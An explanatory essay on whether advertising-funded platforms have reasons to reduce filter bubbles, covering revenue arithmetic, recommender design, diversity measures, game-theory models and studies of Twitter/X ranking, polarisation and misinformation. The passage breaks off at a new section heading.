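# Why platforms paid by engagement may resist reducing filter bubbles, and whether user retention changes the calculation

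## How attention becomes revenue, and what a filter bubble is

Many of the largest social media, video and news services are free to use and make their money by selling advertising. The longer people stay, the more advertisements a service can sell. Most of these services therefore run a recommender system, software that selects and orders the items each user sees, and tune it to pick what that user is most likely to watch or click. Since about 2011, critics have worried that such software limits what people read and watch to what they already like. They call the result a filter bubble.

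Whether platforms would voluntarily show users a wider range of content depends largely on money. Variety may reduce clicks today, but it may also keep users from getting bored and leaving, which matters more to a firm focused on revenue over several years than to one focused on the current quarter.

### The attention economy

In "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" (1971), Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon was writing about the design of organisations, and organisation scholars such as Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, still quote the passage for that purpose. His reasoning also applies to media,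 where articles and videos are almost free to copy but the audience's time is scarce.

An attention economy is a market in which firms compete for people's limited time and earn money from it, mostly by selling advertising. Newspapers and television did this too, but Toriumi and Yamamoto (2024) explain in *Informational Health Toward the Reduction of Risks in the Information Space* that content is packaged differently online. A newspaper was a bundle, so a reader who bought it for the football results also came across the foreign news. Online, each article or clip circulates separately and has to attract its own audience, while the service records every view, click and purchase. Firms call this measured activity "engagement": clicks, viewing time, likes, saves and shares.

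A simple identity connects engagement to income:

ad revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

Suppose a service has one million daily users who each spend 30 minutes on it. It shows one ad every two minutes and earns one cent per ad, so it takes in $150,000 a day. If a change to the feed cuts viewing time by 2 percent, the service loses $3,000 a day, and its managers can see the loss within the week. If the same change also gradually raises the number of users by a little over 2 percent, the loss disappears, though perhaps not for months. A recommender affects time per user directly and quickly, but it affects the number of users slowly, as people decide whether to stay or leave. The firm sets the number of ads per minute separately. The price per ad depends mostly on what advertisers will pay, although a longer record of what someone watches also helps the firm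 target its ads.

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported $59.4 billion of advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026, almost 98 percent of its $60.8 billion total. An average of 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in June, so Meta earned roughly $16.50 in advertising per daily user for the quarter, or 18 cents a day. It showed 14 percent more ads than a year earlier, and the average price per ad rose 12 percent. Because advertising revenue is the number of ads multiplied by their average price, these increases imply growth of just under 28 percent, close to the 27 percent Meta reported. For the following quarter, EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026) put advertising at $63.1 billion of $64.6 billion in total revenue, with 10 percent more ads at prices 14 percent higher.

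Daily users grew only 3 percent in the second quarter, so the average user saw about 11 percent more ads than a year earlier. Part of that increase came from people spending more time on the apps. In the prepared remarks for Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that total time on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage, largely because of better recommendations, and that video time on Facebook had grown 9 percent. Li also credited changes in how many ads the apps show and did not separate the two effects, so her remarks don't show how much of the increase came from recommendations. The attribution to recommendations is Meta's own, but *Meta Q1 2026*, from the trade publication PPC Land, also says that better ranking keeps people on the app longer and so creates more places to put an ad.

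In the same remarks, Meta described a change to Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, as its largest single-release ranking improvement there to date. The change raised sessions on Instagram by 15 basis points, or 0.15 percent. Engineers at a business this large work hard for gains that would seem negligible elsewhere, so a loss of half a percent from a more varied feed would not seem small to them.

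### What a recommender does

A large service holds far more items than anyone could look through, and its software has to fill a screen almost instantly. It usually does so in three steps.

The first step, retrieval, uses quick, rough methods to cut the whole catalogue down to a shortlist of candidates. These include new posts from accounts the user follows, items similar to ones the user has watched, and items popular with people who have similar histories. In the second step, a slower and more accurate model scores each candidate. It estimates how likely the user is to click, like, share or watch to the end, and combines these estimates into one number using weights the firm has chosen. Sorting the shortlist by that number is called engagement ranking. The third step, re-ranking, adjusts the order of the list as a whole, for instance to break up a run of posts from one account.

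The third step exists because the second usually scores each item by itself. Suppose a screen has three slots. Three football clips have predicted click rates of 30, 28 and 27 percent, and a cooking clip has 20 percent. Ranking by engagement fills the screen with football, for an expected total of 0.85 clicks. A rule of at most two clips per topic swaps in the cooking clip and lowers the expected total to 0.78, a drop of 8 percent. But if viewers tire of football after two clips, and the real rate for the third is 15 percent, the all-football screen gets only 0.73 clicks, fewer than the mixed screen. Whether variety reduces clicks depends on how quickly people tire of similar items, which predictions made one item at a time can miss.

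*What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) points out that most working recommenders already diversify to some degree when they re-rank. Instagram tries not to show several posts in a row from the same person, and TikTok mixes in videos from outside a user's expressed preferences. The dispute over incentives is therefore more about how much variety a firm will add, and what kind, than about whether it will add any. Re-ranking can also only reorder the shortlist, so if the first step retrieved only football, no later rule can add cooking.

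### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Recommendation software uses what people click today to choose what to show them tomorrow. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the worry about filter bubbles as a loop with three parts. People engage more with some kinds of content than with others. The recommender, which aims at least partly at engagement, shows them more of those kinds. What they see then shifts their beliefs and tastes, which makes their next choices even more selective.

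These worries predate recommenders by decades. The novelist Philip K. Dick imagined a "homeostatic newspaper", and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, later popularised the "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to each reader's tastes. The law professor Cass Sunstein brought the term "echo chamber" into debates about the internet in 2001. Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*. In one of his demonstrations, friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results prominently featured the uprising, while another's did not mention it.

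Pariser defined the filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us". That wording describes differences between people, whose feeds could be entirely different and still wide-ranging. Later researchers have mostly focused on narrowness. One definition from 2022, which Stray and colleagues list among several incompatible ones, is a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. Following that usage, a filter bubble here means a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by a system that filters by that person's past behaviour. Someone who reads only about sport because nothing else appeals to them is not in a filter bubble unless the software has narrowed the choice further. This causal requirement makes bubbles hard to measure, which is one reason the evidence on how common they are remains mixed.

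An echo chamber forms when people gather with others who think as they do, so that they hear their own opinions repeated and few others. Toriumi and Yamamoto trace echo chambers to the way people choose their connections on social networks, and filter bubbles to algorithms that put a user's preferences first. Either can exist without the other. A private group chat of party loyalists, with messages in order of arrival, can be an echo chamber without a recommender. Someone who watches videos alone and whose feed narrows to knitting is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. On social media the two often overlap, because the recommender also uses the accounts a person follows to infer their preferences.

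A firm can loosen a filter bubble by changing how it retrieves and ranks content. It has less control over an echo chamber, because people may keep choosing to associate with the same people whatever the ranking. Stray and colleagues note that even within the loop, the recommender's design determines only the link from what people engage with to what they see. The other two links depend on psychology and the rest of society.

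### Kinds of diversity, and a way to measure them

"Diversity" has several meanings in this debate, and a service can gain one kind while losing another.

Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how varied consumption is across all users together. Suppose four listeners each divide their time equally between pop and rock. A new recommender then finds each listener's favourite genre, and they end up playing only pop, only rock, only jazz and only folk, respectively. Each listener has gone from two genres to one, while the service has gone from two to four. Something like this happened at Spotify, the audio streaming company. Bengani and colleagues report that when it personalised podcast recommendations, the diversity of each user's listening fell by 11.5 percent while diversity across all users rose by almost 6 percent. A firm could truthfully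 describe that result as a gain in variety and a critic as a loss.

Topic diversity is variety of subjects, genres or styles, while viewpoint diversity is variety of political or moral positions. A feed with football, recipes, climate policy and tax policy covers many topics, but it has a single viewpoint if every political item comes from one party's supporters. A feed entirely about immigration, with pieces from four parties, has one topic but several viewpoints. Evidence about music services applies only to topic diversity, so it doesn't show that people who enjoy a new genre will enjoy an opposing argument.

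Researchers also look at the variety of sources. A six-day study of Google News in Germany, which Bengani and colleagues cite, found that 86 percent of the articles came from eleven outlets. A reader there could see articles on many subjects and still get most of them from a few newsrooms.

To compare feeds, researchers need a number. A common one is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something spreads across categories. If a user gives a share pᵢ of their reading to topic i, then

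H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the topics the user reads, and the unit is the bit. For a user who reads one topic, the only share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so H is 0 bits. For a user who reads four topics equally, each share is ¼, and log₂ ¼ is −2. Each topic contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, and the four together give 2 bits. A third user might read the same four topics but spend 70 percent of the time on one and 10 percent on each of the others. That user scores about 1.36 bits, roughly what someone would score who divided their reading equally among two and a half topics. Entropy thus registers both how many topics there are and how lopsided the reading is.

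The change lowered the entropy of each of the four listeners from 1 bit to 0 but raised the entropy of the whole service from 1 bit to 2.

The entropy score depends on the categories used. The one-party feed above scores 2 bits if its four subjects get equal space, but its political items score 0 if the categories are parties. Entropy also doesn't account for how different the categories are, so football and rugby count as two topics, just as football and opera do. For that reason engineers often use intra-list diversity instead. One common version averages the difference between every pair of items on a screen. This requires a sensible measure of difference, which is easier to build for music genres than for moral positions. It also covers only one screen at a time, so a feed can score well and still show the same mixture every day.

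### Retention and churn

Retention is the share of users still active after a given time, and churn is the share who have left. If 1,000 people join a service in January and 600 are still using it 30 days later, 30-day retention is 60 percent and churn over the same period is 40 percent.

Both figures need a stated period, a rule for who counts as active, and a clear statement of which product or feature they measure. Opening an app once a month is a much weaker test of activity than opening it daily. In the July 2026 remarks, Meta reported "over 80% retention" among people who engage with Shape Your Feed, a Facebook tool for adjusting recommendations. Li gave no period for the figure, which appears to describe continued use of the tool rather than of Facebook.

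Small differences in retention compound. A service that keeps 95 percent of its users each month has 54 percent of them left after a year. One that keeps 96 percent has 61 percent left, which is 13 percent more people to show ads to. Yet a one-point difference is easy to overlook in a single month, and the total number of users can hide it, because a service that loses users quickly still grows if it gains new ones faster. Meta's count of daily users grew by 3 percent in a year, but that is the number of people who joined or returned minus the number who left.

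## The argument that platforms have no short-term reason to diversify

Toriumi and Yamamoto argue that a service funded by advertising gains nothing in the short term by showing people more varied content. Their premise is that anything that reduces views immediately reduces advertising income.

They add that familiar content draws more views than unfamiliar content. A recommender has a record of what each person has opened, so similar items are a safer choice than unfamiliar ones. Unlike a newspaper, a feed does not bundle its items, so each time the service offers an article about foreign affairs in place of a football clip, it gives up the views the clip would probably have drawn.

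Users have little reason to object. They get material that interests them, pay nothing for it and spend almost no time looking for it. They also have trouble noticing what the filter removes, because they never see it. Toriumi and Yamamoto accept that the benefits to users are real, and they describe the filter bubble as an arrangement that suits platforms, media companies and users.

The argument is strong partly because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly. An editor may care about foreign news, and a reader may wish in principle to be better informed. But if the editor changed first, the platform would lose visits, and if the reader changed first, they would find their reading duller.

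Toriumi and Yamamoto also limit the argument to the short term and to cases where a more varied feed lowers viewing. The same paper reports data from a Japanese news app in which readers of varied articles were more likely to keep using the service. Familiar content can also be varied. If someone's history covers football, cookery and tax policy, a feed that matches it would be fairly varied. The argument's premises give a platform no reason to offer variety beyond what a person already clicks on.

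### What variety costs in a single session

Suppose a user clicks on items about topic A with probability 0.30 and on items about topic B with probability 0.20. The service has ten slots to fill.

ten A items: 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 expected clicks

seven A and three B: 7 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 2.7 expected clicks

Each swap costs a tenth of a click, and three swaps cost 10 percent of the total. More generally, if a share s of the slots goes to the less popular topic, the proportion of clicks lost is

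loss = s × (1 − p_B / p_A)

where p_A and p_B are the two click rates. The loss depends on how much variety the service adds and on how far apart the rates are. If the user clicked on B with probability 0.28, the same three swaps would cost only 2 percent. At the original rates, a single B item among a hundred costs a third of a percent. Clicks and sessions are different measures, but that is more than twice the size of the 0.15 percent rise in sessions from Meta's change to Reels.

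The example also shows how ranking can exaggerate a preference. Shown equal numbers of A and B items, this user would click on two B items for every three A items, which is a mild preference. Yet the feed that maximises expected clicks contains only A items, because every A item has a higher click rate than every B item. The same would be true if the rates were 0.30 and 0.29.

This result assumes that click rates stay fixed whatever else is on the screen. Under a different assumption about users, the most profitable feed is mixed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which concerns toxic posts, includes a model in which people view fewer posts the further their feed departs from the mixture they like. An algorithm that maximises engagement then shows toxic posts in exactly the proportion the user likes. If the same model is applied to the topics here, a user who wanted 60 percent A and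 40 percent B would get six A items and four B items. The platform still has no reason to make the feed more varied than the user likes, but it has no reason to make it narrower either. Much of the disagreement about incentives is therefore about whether people respond to items one at a time or to the mixture as a whole.

### The Nash equilibrium claim

Toriumi and Yamamoto suggest that the current information space is in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

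The paper doesn't include a worked-out version of the game, but a simple one has two players. The platform can fill the ten slots with A or use the mixed list. The user can accept the feed as it is or put some effort into topic B, for example by reading enough background to follow it. Suppose the effort raises the user's click rate for B from 0.20 to 0.40 and, because it takes attention, lowers the rate for A from 0.30 to 0.28. If clicks measure what both sides gain from the feed, the results are as follows.

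| Expected clicks | User takes what comes | User puts effort into B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten A items | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Seven A, three B | 2.7 | 3.16 |

When the feed shows only A and the user accepts whatever it shows, the result is 3.0. It falls to 2.7 if only the platform switches to a mixed feed, and to 2.8 if only the user starts making an effort. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, as Toriumi and Yamamoto propose. A mixed feed with an interested user is also a Nash equilibrium, and it gives both sides more, at 3.16. The result would fall to 2.8 if the platform went back to showing only A, or to 2.7 if the user stopped making the effort.

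An equilibrium can therefore be stable without being the best outcome available. Toriumi and Yamamoto seem to have this kind of trap in mind, since they conclude that both sides are stuck in a "local minimum", a state that small changes make worse even though a better one exists. The trap disappears if effort raises the user's interest only slightly. If it had raised the click rate for B only to 0.25, the mixed feed would yield 2.71 clicks and ten A items would yield 2.8, so the platform would go back to showing only A. The narrow feed would then be the only equilibrium. Calling the present situation an equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether a better one exists.

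The claim is true only if the platform cares solely about current views, a varied feed would lose some of those views given people's present habits, and looking elsewhere would take users more effort than it is worth. The last condition is hard to check, because people can weigh an alternative only if they know about it. Toriumi and Yamamoto cite research finding that less than 20 percent of people know that software filters and personalises what they see. That people keep their habits is therefore weak evidence that they are satisfied.

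Clicks may also be a poor measure of what users get. Toriumi and Yamamoto discuss clickbait, headlines and images that attract people regardless of the articles' quality. If a user clicks on A more often but values B more, the platform's payoff no longer matches the user's, and the user may have a reason to move even when the platform doesn't.

The two-player game also leaves out rival services, advertisers and publishers, any of which could change the payoffs. In the game, the user's and the platform's choices are independent, but a real recommender responds to clicks. A user who kept searching for B and clicking on it would eventually see more of it. That user could reach the better equilibrium without any change in the platform's policy, but would enjoy the feed less until the recommender adjusted.

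### The feedback loop

The example took the click rates as known, but a real service has to estimate them from past behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that the feedback loop therefore affects the data too, because the recommender learns from choices that its own earlier suggestions influenced.

A narrow feed can sustain itself even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose a new user likes A and B equally and would click on either with probability 0.25. The service shows ten items of each and, by chance, gets three clicks on A and two on B. It estimates the rates at 0.30 and 0.20 and fills the feed with A. With more data, the estimate for A soon falls to 0.25, but the estimate for B stays at 0.20 because the user never sees another B item. Since A's estimate is still higher, the feed remains full of A indefinitely. A mixed feed would have produced just as many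 clicks, so the fact that a feed is narrow doesn't prove that narrowing it increased engagement.

Tastes may also shift if seeing more of a topic makes people like it more. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a user's interests as changing over time and works out when they become extreme. Narrowing is often fastest when the recommender predicts the user's interests perfectly. It slows down if the service keeps showing some items at random, a practice known as exploration, or keeps adding enough new items to the pool it draws from. Better prediction raises engagement today but can make narrowing worse. At the earlier rates, exploring by giving one slot in ten to B reduces clicks by a little over 3 percent, so a manager who looked only at this week's figures would be tempted to stop.

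Simulations of the feedback loop show that it changes what people consume, but their results differ on whether each person's consumption becomes more or less diverse. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon shopping data and found that the loop increased individual diversity but reduced diversity across all shoppers, as demand concentrated on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates both online retail and music streaming, following users over time while holding fixed how far they adopt the recommendations. In this setup, individual diversity fell with every recommender in both datasets.

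Some of the narrowing may also have causes other than personalisation. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) describes a simulated news service in which the diversity of what people read declined under every method of presenting articles, including showing everyone everything. Only narrowing caused by the software counts as a filter bubble, so the relevant comparison is with showing everyone everything. Recommending articles similar in content to those a person had already read, a common method, reduced diversity the most. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have read, reduced it the least, slightly less than showing everything did.

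*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that this loop, in which recommenders train on data shaped by earlier recommendations, made users behave increasingly alike with each cycle. Users also benefited less from what they consumed, and those who benefited least had become the most alike. If this happens on real services, the arrangement suits some users much less well than Toriumi and Yamamoto suppose. However, all of these results come from theory or simulated behaviour, and they depend on how the simulated users are assumed to choose.

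### When a platform would separate people by opinion

On a social network, people react to each other as well as to their feeds, which gives a platform a different reason to limit the range of opinion. *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2023) studies a platform that spreads articles from user to user and tries to get as many users as possible to share them.

Each user begins with a political leaning. Everyone can see whether an article argues for the left or the right, and how reliable it looks from its source and headline, but nobody can see whether it is true. A user who receives it can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which in the model means publicly disagreeing with it or calling it misleading. Ignoring it pays zero. The payoff from sharing is

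payoff = accuracy + κ × reshares − d × dislikes

where accuracy is positive if the article turns out to be true and negative if it is misleading. The number κ is how much the user enjoys each reshare by a contact, and d is how much each public rebuke hurts.

Users judge an article partly by whether it fits what they already believe. In one of the paper's examples, half the users think there is a 75 percent chance that the right-wing position is correct, and the other half think there is a 25 percent chance. They all see a right-wing article that is equally likely to be true or misinformation. True articles always support the correct position, while misinformation supports either side at random. Using the rules of probability, the right-leaning users conclude that there is a 60 percent chance that the article is true, while the left-leaning users put it at 33 percent.

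The platform then decides, for each article, which users can share it with one another. Spreading an article among people of all opinions gives it the largest possible audience, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the circulation effect. But they also describe a discipline effect. A mixed audience includes people likely to object, and the prospect of a rebuke makes everyone more hesitant to share.

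The platform connects everyone when an article is above a certain level of reliability, because few people object to it and circulation matters more than discipline. Below that level, discipline matters more, so the platform cuts off the users most opposed to the article and circulates it among the rest. In the example, only the right-leaning half receives the right-wing article. The most left-wing user on such a platform would see every left-wing article, however poor, but only the more reliable right-wing ones. The level of reliability an article needs to reach everyone rises as society becomes more polarised or the subject more divisive, so more articles circulate only among people inclined to agree with them.

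This result supports only part of the general claim that platforms have no reason to diversify. It concerns viewpoint diversity, and a platform interested solely in engagement would mix opinions as widely as it could when articles are reliable. In the example, if a regulator removes between a quarter and a half of the misinformation, users rightly trust the remaining content more, and the platform switches from separating the two groups to connecting them. The misinformation that escaped removal then reaches more people than before.

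The result depends on the assumption that users care how their contacts react. If they did not care about reshares and dislikes, they would decide whether to share based only on their own beliefs, and separating them would only shrink the audience. The model therefore fits public posting under a person's own name better than a video feed that people watch in private. It also counts only shares as engagement. On many real services angry comments are engagement too, and a platform that rewarded them might profit from showing people articles they hate.

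*Feed for good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) models how people communicate and learn on social media. In the model, the algorithm that maximises engagement relies too heavily on similarities between users and locks them into echo chambers.

### Ranking by likes and shares

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, objects that models like Acemoglu and colleagues' treat the algorithm as an abstract policy, so they can't be used to identify which part of a recommender causes the problem or what a platform should change. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) is more specific because it studies one setting, the weight a ranking gives to likes and shares compared with clicks.

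In their model, people choose among news items about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a rough idea of the answer, and these ideas cluster around the truth. Most people tend to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list. After reading an item, a person may "highlight" it, meaning like or share it, but only if it comes close to their own view. The platform ranks items by

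popularity = clicks + η × highlights

where η (eta) is the weight on highlights.

People with more extreme views are more likely to highlight items. In the simplest version of the formula, someone exactly in the middle never highlights anything. Someone one standard deviation (a common measure of distance from the average) from the middle highlights suitable items 39 percent of the time, and someone two standard deviations away highlights them 86 percent of the time.

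Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 30 highlights. If only clicks count, the moderate article leads 100 to 60. If each highlight also counts as four clicks, the extreme article leads 180 to 120. It then moves up the list, more people click on it because of its position, and some of them highlight it too.

Germano and colleagues prove that raising the weight η increases total engagement (clicks plus highlights). It also increases polarisation (the gap between what the two sides read) and misinformation (the average distance between what people read and the truth). In their simulations, increasing the weight from 0 to 100 raised polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6. A platform paid by engagement would therefore choose a high weight, even though neither it nor its users set out to polarise anyone.

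The harm depends on people with extreme views being more likely to highlight items they agree with. If everyone were equally likely to do so, most highlights would come from the large group near the middle, and raising the weight would still increase engagement but would reduce polarisation and misinformation. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than ten million American Facebook users, which suggest that people at the political extremes accounted for a larger share of the political and national news that users shared, but not of sport, entertainment and travel news. The conflict between engagement and accuracy may therefore be confined largely to political news.

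Their result on personalisation is more directly about filter bubbles. If the platform keeps a separate ranking for each side and gives less weight to clicks and highlights from the other side, people see more items close to their own opinions and highlight more of them. Engagement and the gap between what the two sides read both rise, whether or not extreme users are the most active, while misinformation hardly changes. The increases come from people's preference for agreeable news, which is close to Toriumi and Yamamoto's premise that familiar content draws more views.

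Some evidence comes from real behaviour. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a similar mechanism in interactive experiments with hundreds of people, updating the rankings as they clicked, and also reports more extreme and polarised news consumption. Germano and colleagues compared surveys from before and after Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018. People who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not. The Italian survey didn't cover Facebook use, so that part of the comparison uses internet use instead. Neither the experiments nor the surveys show how much revenue a platform would lose by ranking differently.

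Neither the model of Acemoglu and colleagues nor that of Germano and colleagues includes users who get bored or annoyed and leave the service. In both, the platform can gain only by getting more activity out of existing users. The models therefore make the short-term argument precise, but they can't show whether it holds over a longer period.

### When a platform might leave an echo chamber alone

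A platform might also tolerate echo chambers for reasons other than engagement. In *When Should Platforms Break Echo Chambers?*, Mostagir and Siderius (2023) model a platform that wants to reduce harm. It runs communities, like the forums on Reddit, and people join the one whose average belief is closest to their own, then adopt that average. If the average falls outside an acceptable range, some members may take harmful action offline.

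The platform can do nothing, ban the community, or quarantine it. Quarantine makes a community harder to find and enter. Reddit quarantined the forum r/The_Donald before banning it in 2020. A ban sends all the members to the community with the next closest views, while a quarantine sends only some. The platform weighs the harm against a fixed cost for each intervention.

The best choice depends on how large the extreme community is compared with its neighbour. Suppose beliefs run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.8 is dangerous. An extreme community has an average belief of 0.9, and its nearest neighbour has 1,000 members with an average of 0.6. A quarantine moves half the members, and the cost of intervening is left out.

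- With 100 extreme members, a ban works. The merged community has an average of about 0.63, and nobody remains above 0.8.
- With 3,000, a ban backfires. The merged community of 4,000 has an average of 0.825, so there are now more people above the line than before. A quarantine moves 1,500 people and brings the neighbour's average to 0.78, leaving only the other 1,500 above the line.
- With 6,000, both measures backfire, since each leaves 7,000 people above the line. The platform does best by leaving the community alone.

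Mostagir and Siderius prove this pattern of ban, quarantine and inaction for the short term. In one of their simulated cases, a quarantine was the best policy at first and a ban the worst, but this order reversed in the long run. Only determined extremists joined the quarantined community, while other newcomers with similar views joined the neighbouring community and gradually made it extremist too.

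This supports the incentive argument less than it may appear to. The platform in the model doesn't profit from the echo chamber, and the model concerns communities with dangerous beliefs, not the range of topics or opinions in an ordinary feed. It does show that mixing people can have a downside even for a firm with good intentions, because contact may spread extreme views as well as moderate them.

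That conclusion depends on the displaced users staying on the service and influencing the community they join next. Mostagir and Siderius note that breakaway platforms usually attract few people at first but can become a serious concern in the long run. If all 3,000 members in the example left after a ban, their old neighbours would be unaffected, but the firm would lose the advertising revenue they bring in. The model accounts for such losses only through the fixed cost of intervening, which is the same for a community of 100 as for one of 6,000.

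## The argument that engagement does not depend on narrow feeds

Critics of the short-term argument dispute its assumption that a platform loses views whenever it shows people something less familiar. They point out that people tire of repetition and react to opponents as well as allies. They also argue that people narrow their own reading and viewing, with or without software, and that a platform must send viewers to many creators to keep them producing. If the critics are right, a firm paid by engagement can run a fairly varied feed without losing money, although the variety may not be the kind that people worried about filter bubbles want.

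### Tiring of repetition

Economists use the word satiation for the way each extra helping of the same thing gives less pleasure than the one before. The earlier example of a user who clicks on topic A with probability 0.30 and on topic B with probability 0.20 left satiation out, so ten A items earned more clicks than any mixture. Suppose instead that every item the user sees on a topic lowers the click rate for the next item on that topic by 10 percent:

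topic A: 0.300, 0.270, 0.243, 0.219, 0.197, 0.177, 0.159, 0.143 ...

topic B: 0.200, 0.180, 0.162, 0.146 ...

The service fills its ten slots with the items that have the highest numbers in the two rows, seven from A and three from B. This mixed feed has 2.11 expected clicks, compared with 1.95 for ten A items. With satiation, then, the mixture gets 8 percent more clicks than the narrow feed, whereas with fixed click rates it got 10 percent fewer.

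How much variety pays depends on how quickly people tire. Topic B earns a place in the ten slots once the tenth A item would attract fewer clicks than the first B item:

p_A × (1 − d)⁹ < p_B

where d is the drop in the click rate after each item. At rates of 0.30 and 0.20, this happens when d is above about 4.4 percent. If d is 2 percent, the platform still does best with ten A items. If d is 50 percent, it does best by dividing the slots equally.

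Satiation gives a platform a reason to rotate among topics a user already likes, but little reason to show anything else. Suppose the user would click on a third topic, C, 10 percent of the time. The last item added to the mixed feed had a click rate of 15.9 percent, so C never appears. A feed that allowed for boredom might alternate football with cookery and still leave out foreign news, or the other party's case on tax. Boredom also wears off. If the user's interest in A recovers overnight, the most profitable feed is the same mixture every day.

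### Conflict as a source of engagement

People also reply to and share posts because they find them annoying. A ranking that favors posts that provoke this reaction could show people more of their opponents' posts than they would otherwise see, the opposite of what the filter-bubble account predicts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what Twitter's ranking promoted in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the personalised timeline would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order, judging the emotions in each one and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets,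 they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The list of recent tweets reflects whom people chose to follow, so the differences between the two lists show what the ranking added. The table gives those differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
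| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with this ranking than with a chronological timeline. The company therefore gained activity from a ranking that showed people political tweets they liked less than the ones they would have seen without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement depends on giving people agreeable material.

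Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline by choosing, from the same roughly twenty tweets per person, the ten that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. In this sample, ranking by engagement gave people more contact with their political opponents than ranking by their stated wishes did. A platform that replaced clicks with survey answers might therefore produce a calmer feed with a narrower range of political views. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided this problem.

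These comparisons are limited because Twitter's ranking had already picked about half the tweets in the pool, which may have left few civil posts by opponents that people might have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. And a more partisan feed is not necessarily more diverse, since a timeline full of allies attacking the other party would score high on both partisanship and hostility.

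Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) give a reason to take that possibility seriously. Their *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, conducted at about the same time, found that Twitter amplified like-minded friends for left-leaning participants. Milli and colleagues note that the audit also found more emotional content in the ranked timeline than in a chronological one. Both results would follow if people engage heavily with their own side's attacks on the other.

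A later study traces the role of conflict to particular kinds of engagement. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in September and October 2024, using a psychologists' list of 19 that includes tradition and caring, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But from those same accounts, X's ranking promoted values that conflicted with the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch persisted for Democrats, while Republicans showed a very weak match.

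Replies may explain the pattern. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values, but the posts Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with theirs. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times the weight, a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.10. A post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of an angry reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so it ranks higher. A reply also trains the software to show the user more posts of that kind.

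The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, and just 149 participants supplied usable engagement data. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test. Values are also only loosely connected to political positions, since people in either party can post about family tradition.

Ranking can widen the range of views one group sees and narrow it for another. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The algorithm promoted conservative content and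 demoted posts from traditional media, which would tend to show liberal users more opposing material and conservative users more that they agree with.

### How much people narrow their own feeds

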